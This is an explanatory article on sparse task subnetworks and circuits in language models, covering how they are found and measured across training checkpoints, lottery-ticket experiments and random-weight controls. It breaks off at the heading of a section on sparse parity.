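# Sparse task subnetworks during training and the order in which language models acquire skills

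## What a task subnetwork is and how it is followed through training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Training starts with random numbers in the network and adjusts them over many thousands of steps. The network acquires separate skills as it trains, such as making verbs agree with their subjects or recalling facts, and the finished model often uses only a small part of itself for one of these skills. In a well-known example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*) gave GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They attributed most of the computation for this task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information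 from one word to another.

A subnetwork is any subset of a model's weights, neurons, attention heads or connections that researchers study as a unit. A circuit is a subnetwork whose connected components together carry out a task in a way that someone has explained. Lepori, Pavlick and Serre (2023) make roughly the same distinction in *NeuroSurgeon*. It is useful because an automated search can find a subnetwork that performs a task without anyone knowing how. The full model is the trained network with nothing removed.

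Much of this research looks at finished models. Researchers can use copies of a model saved during training to study when a subnetwork forms, whether it can do the task as well as the full model at that point, and whether the same parts still perform the task a hundred thousand steps later. Following several tasks through one training run also gives evidence about the order in which the model acquires skills.

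### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, 2,048 of them in a model called Pythia 1B. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this running sum, the residual stream, as

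r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the list after layer i, a(i) is the attention output and m(i) is the MLP output. After the last layer the model converts the sum into a score for every possible next token. Since each block's contribution is a separate term in a sum, a researcher can take out or replace one term and let the later layers recompute. Nearly every experiment on subnetworks relies on this.

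An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For the current token, each head computes how much information to take from each earlier token, then adds a transformed version of that information to the current token's representation. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject "keys" is plural, but the model predicts the verb at "cabinet", three tokens later, so at least one head must carry the subject's number to that position.

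The MLP block works on one token position at a time. It computes several thousand intermediate values, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and mixes them back into the residual stream. Each intermediate value is an MLP neuron, and its size on a given input is the neuron's activation. On a benchmark of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they used neuron activations than when they used the block's output.

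Weights are the learned numbers in the matrices that do all this. They stay fixed once training stops, whereas activations differ with every input.

Sparsity is the share of a model's parts left out of the subnetwork, so it depends heavily on what one counts as a part. Pythia 1B has 128 heads (8 in each of 16 layers), 131,072 MLP neurons (8,192 per layer) and about 806 million weights outside the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small contains 26 heads, which is 18% of the model's heads. They count each head separately at each token position, which makes the circuit 1.1% of the total. Percentages from studies that count different units are therefore not directly comparable.

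### Checkpoints and open model suites

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Until 2023, few public models came with enough checkpoints to follow training closely. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, have 154 each. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and each size was trained once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a version with duplicates removed. A training run lasts 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or about 300 billion tokens in total.

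The spacing of the checkpoints suits skills that appear early. Biderman and colleagues saved the untrained model, then steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and after that every thousandth step. But if a model fails a test at step 1,000 and passes it at step 2,000, the change happened somewhere within 2.1 billion tokens, and nobody can locate it more precisely without retraining.

All the Pythia models were trained on their data in the same order, which makes sizes easy to compare. But if two sizes learn skills in the same sequence, the order of the text might be the reason. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to check this by adding nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each run has its own seed, the random number that determines the starting weights and the contents of the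 training batches. Two of the 410-million-weight runs, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers, with sudden spikes in the training loss and unusual final accuracy. Someone who studied only one of those two runs could have mistaken its unusual behavior for a general pattern. The suite has no extra seeds above 410 million weights, so findings on larger Pythia models are usually based on a single run.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), is larger and newer. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first release, which came with more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, along with the training text and tools for looking up which text the model saw at each step. OLMo 2 followed in November 2024 and Olmo 3 in November 2025, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). Recent work tends to combine the suites. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses OLMo 2 and 3, Pythia, and two models from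 the LLM360 project, with about 20 checkpoints per model within the first trillion tokens. Pythia remains the more detailed record of the earliest training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) samples eleven Pythia checkpoints up to step 512, but its only Olmo 3 checkpoint before step 1,000 is the untrained model.

### Scoring components

One way to find a subnetwork is to score every component by its effect on the task and keep those with the highest scores. The direct way to measure that effect is to ablate the component, which means replacing its output with zero or with its average, and see how much worse the model does. The ACDC algorithm does this for each connection between components in turn and drops those with little effect. The computation required grows with the number of connections, and CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta,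 has 3.88 million.

Attribution methods estimate the same effects from gradients, which come out of one pass backwards through the network for all components at once. Take a sentence x, a counterpart x′ that calls for the other verb, and a measure m of how strongly the model favours the right verb on x. The score of a neuron v is then roughly

score(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] × ∂m/∂v

The first factor is how much the neuron's activation differs between the two sentences, and the second is how steeply m changes with that activation. A neuron scores high only if both factors are large.

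The gradient is only locally accurate, and competing methods try to correct for this. Integrated gradients averages it over several points between the two activations; Arora and colleagues used ten. They got better results from RelP, which takes a single gradient on a version of the model whose nonlinear operations are frozen at their values for that input. With RelP, about 200 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were enough for a nearly perfect agreement circuit by the measures defined below. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) also use RelP in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, but only to list candidates, which they then test by intervention. This seems an appropriate way to use an approximation.

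### Learning a mask

The other approach treats the choice of parts as an optimisation problem. The researcher freezes the model's weights and gives each part a number z between 0 (leave out) and 1 (keep). These numbers form the mask, and they are all that the procedure trains. The objective is

L(z) = task loss(z) + λ × (number of parts kept)

The task loss measures how badly the masked model does, and λ, the sparsity weight, is the penalty added for each part kept. If λ is 0.01, a part is kept only if leaving it out would raise the task loss by more than 0.01.

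Gradient descent needs smooth quantities, so the values of z start as fractions. The procedure gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1, and a cutoff then turns them into a yes-or-no list. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, do this for individual weights. They divide the penalty by the total number of weights, so that it measures the share kept. As a result, the same λ penalizes each weight less in a larger model. They try values of λ from 0 to 1,000. When λ is 0, about half of the weights usually stay in, because nothing pushes most of them either way. For their main analyses they use λ = 10 in Pythia 160M and λ = 100 in Pythia 1B, which both work out at about 0.00000012 units of loss per weight.

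Masks can also cover connections. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) learn one mask value per connection and train towards a target sparsity instead of setting a fixed sparsity penalty. Where the mask removes a connection, they substitute the activation the model produces on a corrupted version of the sentence, such as one with a different name.

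Bhaskar and colleagues object that scoring rates each connection without regard to which others are present. A mask search chooses all the parts together, but it has two drawbacks. First, the search is itself a kind of training, so it may assemble the behaviour from parts that the full model does not use for it. Chang and Bergen grant that the method might seem too strong for this reason, and they add controls such as random subnetworks of the same size. Second, computing masks for many checkpoints is slow. Each of Chang and Bergen's masks takes four to twelve hours on one graphics processor, so the 80 masks needed for 16 checkpoints and five values of λ would take roughly two to six weeks per model.

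### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose a search has returned a group of 20 neurons. Whether it found the right ones depends on what happens to the model's behaviour when someone interferes with them, and for agreement a convenient measure of behaviour is the log-probability gap:

G = log p("is") − log p("are")

A gap of zero means the two verbs are equally likely. The numbers below are invented, though the first four are similar in size to those Yao and colleagues measured in a real model. Real studies average over many sentence pairs.

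| Invented example | Gap |
|---|---|
| Full model, "The key to the cabinet" | +4.0 |
| Full model, "The keys to the cabinet" | −4.0 |
| Singular sentence, the 20 neurons ablated | +1.0 |
| Singular sentence, the 20 neurons given their activations from the plural sentence | −2.4 |
| Singular sentence, everything except the 20 neurons ablated | +0.6 |
| Singular sentence, everything ablated | 0.0 |

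Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when one ablates the group C inside the full model. In the form that Yao and colleagues use,

Necessity(C) = (G_full − G_ablated) / G_full = (4.0 − 1.0) / 4.0 = 75%

The ablated model still gives "is" about 2.7 times the probability of "are", so measuring accuracy alone would reveal no damage on this sentence. This is a good reason to measure the gap as well.

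Sufficiency, in the sense of Yao and colleagues, comes from a swap. They run the model on the singular sentence but put in the activations that the group has on the plural one:

Sufficiency(C) = (G_full − G_swapped) / (G_full − G_opposite) = (4.0 − (−2.4)) / (4.0 − (−4.0)) = 80%

G_opposite is the full model's gap on the plural sentence. A score of 100% would mean that swapping 20 neurons has the same effect as swapping the subject. A score of 50%, in a symmetric case like this one, would mean that the model assigns "is" and "are" equal probability.

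Faithfulness and completeness go back to Wang and colleagues. The normalised versions here follow *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and Arora and colleagues, with M for the full model, M∖C for the model without the group, and ∅ for the model with everything ablated:

Faithfulness(C) = (G(C) − G(∅)) / (G(M) − G(∅)) = (0.6 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.15

Completeness(C) = (G(M∖C) − G(∅)) / (G(M) − G(∅)) = (1.0 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.25

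A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better. When the fully ablated model has a gap of zero, as it does here, completeness equals one minus necessity.

A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1, the score of the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in a small Pythia model, meaning its gap was more than three times the full model's, and 0.07 for a circuit in another model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads alone keeps about 60% of the full model's margin, while a larger set of 189 does better than the intact model. Circuits can probably outperform the full model because they can leave out parts that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small.

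Completeness, in its original version, is impractical to test. A circuit and the full model should still behave alike when any subset of the circuit's parts is removed from both, and there are far too many subsets to try. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a test that needs less computation, removing the whole circuit and testing what remains, as the formula above does. Completeness still matters because many different circuits can reach the same faithfulness, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out, and only a circuit that is also complete should be close to unique.

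### Running a subnetwork alone and intervening on it

The invented group can have a sufficiency of 80% and a faithfulness of only 0.15 because the swap happens inside a working model. Other neurons still recognise the nouns, heads still carry information forward, and later layers still turn a signal for "plural" into the word "are". The group can therefore control the choice of verb without being able to produce it, just as a thermostat controls the temperature of a house but cannot heat it without a boiler. Chang and Bergen argue on these grounds that experiments inside the full model cannot establish sufficiency. By their definition, a circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when added to a minimal subnetwork whose workings are already understood. That subnetwork can be empty, as in their own experiments, but they criticise earlier work for always starting from an empty one,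 because this cannot show how one circuit builds on another. Yao and colleagues chose the swap deliberately, because for a single head it is hard to say what "everything else" should cover.

Researchers who claim that a subnetwork matches the full model have to run it with the rest of the model removed and compare performance. They also have to say whether it matches as found or only after further training. Bhaskar and colleagues report that, without further training, 0.04% of CodeLlama-13B's connections match the full model's performance on a task about true-or-false expressions.

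"Removed" has different meanings in different papers. Chang and Bergen set the other weights to zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing a component's output gave noisy results, since later layers may depend on its usual level. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences. This average keeps information the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the rest of the model still contributes a little. They also left every MLP block in place when they tested their 26 heads, and the model could not do the task at all when they removed every MLP after the first layer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* likewise starts its faithfulness test at layer 2, leaving the earliest layers untouched.

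In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) use a test that falls between the two. They keep a small group of neurons and ablate the other MLP neurons only in the layers where the group has members. The attention heads and the remaining layers stay intact. In one case, they nearly preserved Llama 3.1 8B's predictions after the word "an" by keeping six neurons, plus four others that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. The same six layers hold 86,016 neurons. Shilov and colleagues also call this sufficiency, so the meaning of the term depends on the test used.

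A subnetwork can also perform a task well on its own even though removing it from the full model does little harm. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name only when the usual heads are disabled. When a model has such backups, the effect of ablating the usual heads understates how much they normally contribute.

### What can change between checkpoints

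With these tools, a researcher can measure the behaviour, the subnetwork's size and its membership at each checkpoint. These three do not necessarily change together.

Behaviour is what the full model does on the task, measured by accuracy or by the gap. A skill's point of emergence is the first checkpoint at which the model passes a stated test. This point depends on the test, so the same skill will emerge later under a strict pass mark than under a lenient one.

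A subnetwork's size is the smallest number of parts that reaches a fixed score, such as the fewest top-ranked neurons with both necessity and sufficiency of at least 50%. If size falls while behaviour stays level, the model may have concentrated the same skill in fewer places. But measured size also depends on how well the attribution method ranks neurons, so it can fall just because the ranking is better at later checkpoints.

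A subnetwork's membership is the set of neurons or weights that belong to it. Within one training run, membership can be compared across checkpoints by counting the neurons two lists share, because each neuron keeps the same position throughout. This count is meaningless between seeds, since random starting weights give no reason for neurons in the same position to learn the same function. Within a run, an overlap is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it exceeds what chance would produce. Two random sets of 20 neurons from Pythia 1B would almost never have a member in common, so an overlap of 15 is strong evidence that a mechanism has persisted. But two random masks that each keep half of the weights would share half of their members even with no common mechanism. A low overlap is harder to interpret, because a model may contain several subnetworks that pass the same test, and the search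 may have returned a different one.

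## Can a sparse subnetwork match the full model early in training?

A subnetwork from an early checkpoint can match the full model's accuracy either after researchers remove the other weights and train the remaining ones further, or as found, with its weights unchanged. In some image classifiers, subnetworks can match after further training from a point less than 1% of the way through a run, although researchers had to finish the run to learn which weights to keep. A subnetwork can match as found even in an untrained network, because the search for which weights to keep can itself create the ability. Neither result shows that the full model has already formed a subnetwork for the task.

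### Train, prune, rewind, retrain

Engineers can often delete, or prune, more than 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Training the small network from the start would save a lot of computation, but pruned networks tend to learn slowly and end up less accurate when they start from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that some of them train well if they keep the starting weights they had inside the full model. Their procedure has four steps:

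1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the weights that have ended up closest to zero. The list of survivors is the mask.
4. Return each surviving weight to its value in the saved copy, which is called rewinding, and train this subnetwork alone.

Frankle and Carbin mostly pruned in rounds. In their simplest network, they removed about 20% of the remaining weights each round, so 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain after n rounds. Reaching 3.5% takes 15 rounds, and each round requires a complete training run.

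Suppose the full model, with starting weights θ₀, reaches test accuracy a after j steps. The hypothesis is that there is a mask m that keeps only a small share of the weights and for which the network m ⊙ θ₀ (the starting weights with everything outside the mask set to zero) reaches at least accuracy a in at most j steps when trained alone. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its connections happened to get good starting weights.

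They first tested this on LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full model. One with 3.6% was still about as fast and as accurate as the full model. They then kept the masks but drew new random starting weights. With these, accuracy began to fall below the full model's when 21% of the weights were left, compared with 2.9% for the original starting weights. The choice of connections therefore explains only part of the subnetworks' performance.

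These results concern how well a subnetwork can learn. A winning ticket at step 0 may not be able to read digits yet, so its existence is not evidence that the model has acquired a skill.

### Why rewinding to step 0 often fails

The procedure often fails on harder tasks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested it on ResNet-20, which sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The full model reached 91.7% accuracy. A subnetwork that kept 16.8% of the weights and was rewound to step 0 reached 88.5%, no better than the 88.6% reached by a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size.

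To fix this, they returned the surviving weights to their values at step k of the full model's training instead of their original values. ResNet-20 subnetworks began to match the full model when k was about 500 of 63,000 steps. VGG-16, a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, needed about 1,000 steps. ResNet-50, which classifies the much larger ImageNet collection, needed about five passes through the data, or 5.5% of its training.

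The likely reason is that the outcome of training is still unsettled at step 0. To measure this, Frankle and colleagues took a network at step k and trained two copies of it to the end, showing them the same images in different random orders. They then mixed the two sets of final weights:

W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α running from 0 to 1

They call the network stable at step k if the error along this line never rises more than two percentage points above the two copies' average. This means, roughly, that the two copies have found the same solution. Copies of the full ResNet-20 that started from step 0 failed this test badly, and some mixtures of the two did no better than random guessing.

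At these sparsity levels, pruned subnetworks matched the full model only when they were stable, and those of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable and began to match at about the same step. One plausible interpretation is that a mask suits the solution that the completed run found. If retraining from step 0 can lead to a different solution, the mask may keep the wrong weights for it. The evidence is a correlation, but it also holds when the training recipe changes. With a lower learning rate, or one that rises gradually at the start, subnetworks of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 are stable and match the full model from step 0.

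Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, studied what a network needs from those first few hundred steps. They found that 400 steps were enough on CIFAR-10 and 800 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. On CIFAR-100, repeatedly showing the network a random 4.1% of the images prepared it as well as the same number of steps on the whole dataset. They also compared easy and hard images, where "easy" images are those on which networks are already close to the right answer early in training. Training on only the easiest images halved the number of steps needed, whereas training on the hardest ones did harm. When Paul and colleagues scrambled 10% or 50% of the labels, a random sample no longer worked but the easiest images still did. This phase seems to provide something fairly coarse that a few clear examples can teach.

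The mask comes from many complete training runs, and only the weights' values come from step 400, so these results don't mean that anyone could have picked out the subnetwork at that step. Paul and colleagues describe the mask search as a compute-intensive "oracle" for this reason, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) similarly criticizes the original hypothesis because finding the tickets before training the full model is very hard. Successful rewinding shows that the weights at step 400 are a good starting point for a certain set of connections, but not whether the full model was using those connections for anything at that step.

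The share of weights kept also matters. Frankle and colleagues found that random subnetworks match the full model if they keep more than 80% of the weights in ResNet-20, or more than 16.8% in VGG-16. Pruned subnetworks stop matching below 13.4% in ResNet-20 and 1.2% in VGG-16. Only matches between those limits are evidence about the choice of weights.

These experiments used image classifiers. According to *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), later work also found winning tickets in transformers, again by resetting the weights to the values they had after some training rather than to their initial values.

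### When the mask has to come from the early checkpoint

An early match seems less likely if the researcher can use only the current checkpoint to choose the subnetwork. In *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?*, Wolfe, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a full model for t steps and then chose a subnetwork from it. They started with an empty network and repeatedly added whichever neuron reduced the loss most. In their deeper networks, they did the same with channels, which are groups of weights that each detect one visual pattern.

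On CIFAR-10 they trained for 80,000 steps, chose a subnetwork every 20,000, and gave each one 2,500 further steps of training. These are the test accuracies, in percent, for a network called MobileNetV2 on training sets of three sizes:

| Training images | Subnetwork from step 20,000 | From step 40,000 | From step 60,000 | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 83.1 |
| 30,000 | 80.2 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 87.6 |
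| 50,000 | 86.7 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

With 10,000 or 30,000 images, the subnetwork overtakes the full model between steps 20,000 and 40,000. With 50,000 images, it does so between steps 40,000 and 60,000, well over halfway through the run. These subnetworks were also hardly sparse, since they kept about 80% of the weights.

The contrast with Frankle and colleagues' 500 steps comes largely from how the two experiments were set up. Frankle and colleagues took the mask from the end of training and trained the subnetwork for the remaining 62,500 steps. Wolfe and colleagues took the mask from the checkpoint itself and retrained the subnetwork only briefly.

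Wolfe and colleagues also compare datasets and conclude that larger ones need more training before a good subnetwork can be found. This took roughly 8,000 steps on MNIST, 60,000 on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 on ImageNet. Their three CIFAR-10 training sets support the conclusion better than the comparison between datasets. They used up to 50,000 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, so something other than dataset size must explain the jump from 8,000 to 60,000 steps, such as harder images or different networks. The MNIST figure is also the full length of that training run. On ImageNet, accuracy levelled off after 100 of 150 passes through the data, with the best subnetworks still slightly below the full model (71.5% against 71.7% for MobileNetV2).

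They also offer a theorem for networks with two layers. It guarantees that a subnetwork's training loss keeps falling as neurons are added, provided the full model has trained for at least about

t ≈ log k / [−log(1 − c·d/m²)]

steps, where k is the number of selection rounds, d is the number of values in each input, m is the number of training examples and c is a constant. Wolfe and colleagues describe this threshold as logarithmic in the size of the dataset. The formula implies something much steeper. When m² is large compared with d, the denominator is close to c·d/m², so the threshold is close to (m²/cd) × log k, and doubling the dataset roughly quadruples it. The logarithm applies to the number of selection rounds. A threshold for a guarantee can be far higher than what a network needs in practice, and here it probably is. In the table, five times as many images required at most three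 times as many steps.

### Training a random 1% of a language model's weights

Much of the related work on language models studies which weights of a finished model have to change for it to learn a new task. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. When they trained just those weights, starting from the original model, the resulting model performed as well as or better than the fully fine-tuned one and had almost identical weights.

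Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) had already reported small task-specific regions in fine-tuned models, in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the region emerges from ordinary training, without pruning. Both findings suggest, but do not establish, that the new skill is located in the subnetwork. Mukherjee and colleagues note that changing only a task-specific subnetwork can reduce the forgetting of older skills.

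Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, drew 20 random masks that each selected 1% of the roughly 1.5 billion weights in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. For each mask, they ran reinforcement learning on maths problems and updated only the selected weights. They report that all 20 masks matched or beat full fine-tuning, although elsewhere in the paper they write "nearly all". They found the same pattern in a smaller model that learned to sort names alphabetically.

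The masks barely overlapped. Each contained about 15 million weights, and two random masks of that size share about 150,000. Together they cover about 29.85 million weights, so the shared fraction is 0.005, which matches the value Adewuyi and colleagues measured. This small overlap was expected because they drew the masks at random. It is more interesting that the masks all worked despite sharing so few weights.

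If 20 nearly separate sets of weights are each sufficient for a skill, then the sufficiency of any one set is weak evidence that the skill is located there. The subnetwork that Mukherjee and colleagues found does differ from a random 1% of the weights, because training it alone reproduces almost the same final weights as full training. It shows where a particular training run made its changes, but many other sets of changes might have produced the same skill.

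"Subnetwork" also has a weaker meaning here than in the lottery ticket experiments, because the other 99% of the weights are frozen at their old values but still contribute to every answer. A random 1% of Qwen2.5 would presumably produce nonsense on its own. The experiment shows that a small adjustment almost anywhere in a trained model can be enough to make it better at maths.

Adewuyi and colleagues attribute this to the small changes that reinforcement learning makes at each step. In the 490-million-weight version of Qwen2.5, they estimate that the gradients point mostly in about 44 independent directions. If each direction is spread over very many weights, a random 4.9 million of them (1%) can approximate a move in any of the 44. Performance stayed close to full fine-tuning down to 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%. But 0.01% of that model is still about 49,000 weights, far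 more than 44, so the number of directions alone cannot explain why the method fails there.

The result has limits. The runs with 1% of the weights used a learning rate 100 times higher than full fine-tuning and collapsed more often. No model had more than 1.5 billion weights. Adewuyi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random masks succeeded in supervised fine-tuning of language models but failed on vision tasks.

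In other cases the choice of weights matters. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several ways of improving Llama 3.1 8B in 12 languages. Training neurons associated with the target language gave the largest gains and barely changed the general ability score, which went from 63.1 to 63.0. Training a random subset of neurons gave smaller gains and did some damage to general ability. This difference is better evidence about where a language ability is located than showing only that training a subset is enough.

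### Masks over untrained weights

The most important experiments on whether a subnetwork can match the full model as found, without further training, use networks that have never been trained. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) report in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* that Zhou and colleagues reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by learning masks over random weights, compared with about 10% for guessing.

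Ramanujan and colleagues then did considerably better. They gave each weight a score and kept the highest-scoring share in each layer. For a weight w that connects neuron u to neuron v, they updated the score s by

s ← s − α × (∂L/∂I) × Z × w

where α is the learning rate, L is the loss, I is the total input to v and Z is the output of u. The factor ∂L/∂I measures whether a larger input to v would raise or lower the loss, and Z × w is what this connection would contribute to that input. The score rises when the contribution would push the loss down. A weight outside the current subnetwork can therefore earn its way back in.

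In sufficiently deep networks, this gave subnetworks of random weights that did as well on CIFAR-10 as the same network after normal training. On ImageNet, a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 matched a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network. Ramanujan and colleagues explain why this is possible. If a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of resembling a good trained network, the chance that none of S subnetworks does is about (1 − q)^S. The number of subnetworks grows so quickly with network size that this chance approaches zero.

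These results confirm that searching for a mask is a kind of training. An untrained network has not learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, but a mask search can still find a subnetwork in it that classifies them accurately. If the same kind of search finds a subnetwork that does well on verb agreement at step 1,000 of a language model's training, some or all of that ability may come from the search rather than from the model's training.

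Pruning by the size of the trained weights can have a similar effect. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained very small networks to recognise whether an input satisfies a logical formula of the form "all of these four variables are true, or all of those four are". In one representative run, the full model reached an accuracy of 0.978. They kept the largest 25% of the trained weights in its main hidden layer and measured the masked network in three states:

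| Weights under the mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained values, no further training | 0.725 |
| Untrained starting values | 0.856 |
| Starting values, then retrained | 0.963 |

The mask works better on untrained weights than on the trained weights it came from. It must therefore carry information about the task, which it can only have got from the completed training run. Retraining then brought the subnetwork close to the full model's accuracy, but partly rebuilt the computation in different neurons. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas, and most of their examples have 16 or 32 hidden neurons.

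### Random-weight controls

One can estimate how much a search contributes by running it again on a network with random weights. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, did this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They learned masks over its neurons, together with a small output layer, for three tasks: labelling parts of speech, working out which words depend on which (dependency parsing), and finding names of people and places. They repeated the search after replacing the weights in BERT's layers with random ones, and again after also randomising its embeddings, the table that turns words into numbers. The scores are percentages, on the usual measure for each task:

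| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers | Random layers and embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labelling | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

A score of 87% means different things in the first two rows because the random-layer baselines are so different. In parsing, 87% is about 33 points above what the search achieved with random layers, so most of the ability above that baseline must come from what BERT's layers had learned. In part-of-speech labelling, the search reaches 87.5% even with random layers, because the embeddings identify each word and many English words are nearly always the same part of speech.

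Cao and colleagues also restricted the search by dividing BERT's layers into 72 large blocks of weights and allowing only one on-off choice for each. The search still reached high accuracy on part-of-speech labelling and parsing. Because 72 on-off choices seem too few to build a parser from scratch, the trained weights probably already contained most of one. The surviving weights were concentrated in particular layers of the trained model but spread evenly over the layers of the random one.

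A more recent study of speech models gives less reassuring numbers. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, searched for small sets of weights and connections in HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two transformers that turn recorded speech into a form that other programs can use. Their control replaced both the model and its output layer with random weights. These are the test accuracies for Wav2Vec 2.0, in percent:

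| Task | Full trained model | Subnetwork of trained model | Subnetwork of random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the vowel (15 options) | 55.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 |
| Identify the consonant (24 options) | 48.1 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Spot a keyword | 89.8 | 94.1 | 78.1 |
| Recognise an emotion | 59.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |
| Detect fake speech | 92.0 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

The trained model scores 5 to 24 points higher on the first four tasks, so training matters. It has no advantage on fake speech, but that may only be because one of the two answers is correct for most of the recordings. A network could then score 89% without distinguishing real speech from fake.

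The vowel and consonant results pose the biggest problem for using a match with the full model as a test for a circuit. On vowels, a subnetwork of random weights beats the full trained model by 19 points, so by that test alone an untrained network contains a vowel circuit. Part of the problem is that the full model was a weak baseline. Wei and colleagues froze it and trained only a new output layer for each task, whereas the subnetwork search could reshape the whole network to suit the task. They acknowledge that a search adds trainable values and can work somewhat like fine-tuning.

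### What a claim of early matching needs

Some studies test the same subnetwork at different points in training. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) trains language models on an artificial language of interleaved brackets, then on natural language. The researchers identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most after the bracket phase and tested them again after the natural-language phase. Those heads did much better than random halves, and the other half did poorly. This is good evidence that the model reused a subnetwork that had formed early. It does not show that the subnetwork matched the full model while it was forming, and a subnetwork with half of the heads is not very sparse.

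Chang and Bergen extract masks at many checkpoints of the same model, but they compare them with simple word-pair statistics instead of the full model's performance. The choice of comparison matters a lot early in training. At step 0, a language model chooses between "is" and "are" roughly at random, and so does almost any subnetwork, so matching the full model at the same checkpoint means little until the full model is clearly better than chance. If a subnetwork matches the finished model long before the full model does, the mask search has probably added some ability that the full model lacked at that checkpoint.

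The researcher should also choose the mask without using weights from later in training. They should report how much training the subnetwork received afterwards and whether the other weights were removed or only frozen. A subnetwork that trains alone for another 60,000 steps could learn a skill that neither it nor the full model had at the checkpoint.

Two controls are necessary: random subsets of the same size, and the same search on untrained weights. The second is easy to run on Pythia's step-0 checkpoints. Suppose a search at step 1,000 finds a group of neurons that picks the right verb 80% of the time, while the full model at that step is right 70% of the time. If the same search at step 0 gives 76%, the first 1,000 steps of training added only four points to the accuracy found by the search.

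Even a subnetwork that passes both controls may not be the one the full model uses. Testing this requires ablating the subnetwork inside the full model at the same checkpoint and comparing the damage with that from ablating random subnetworks of the same size. If the model still chooses the right verb, either other parts of it can take over the task or they were already doing it.

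## Sparse parity: a toy problem in which the order of skills can be calculated

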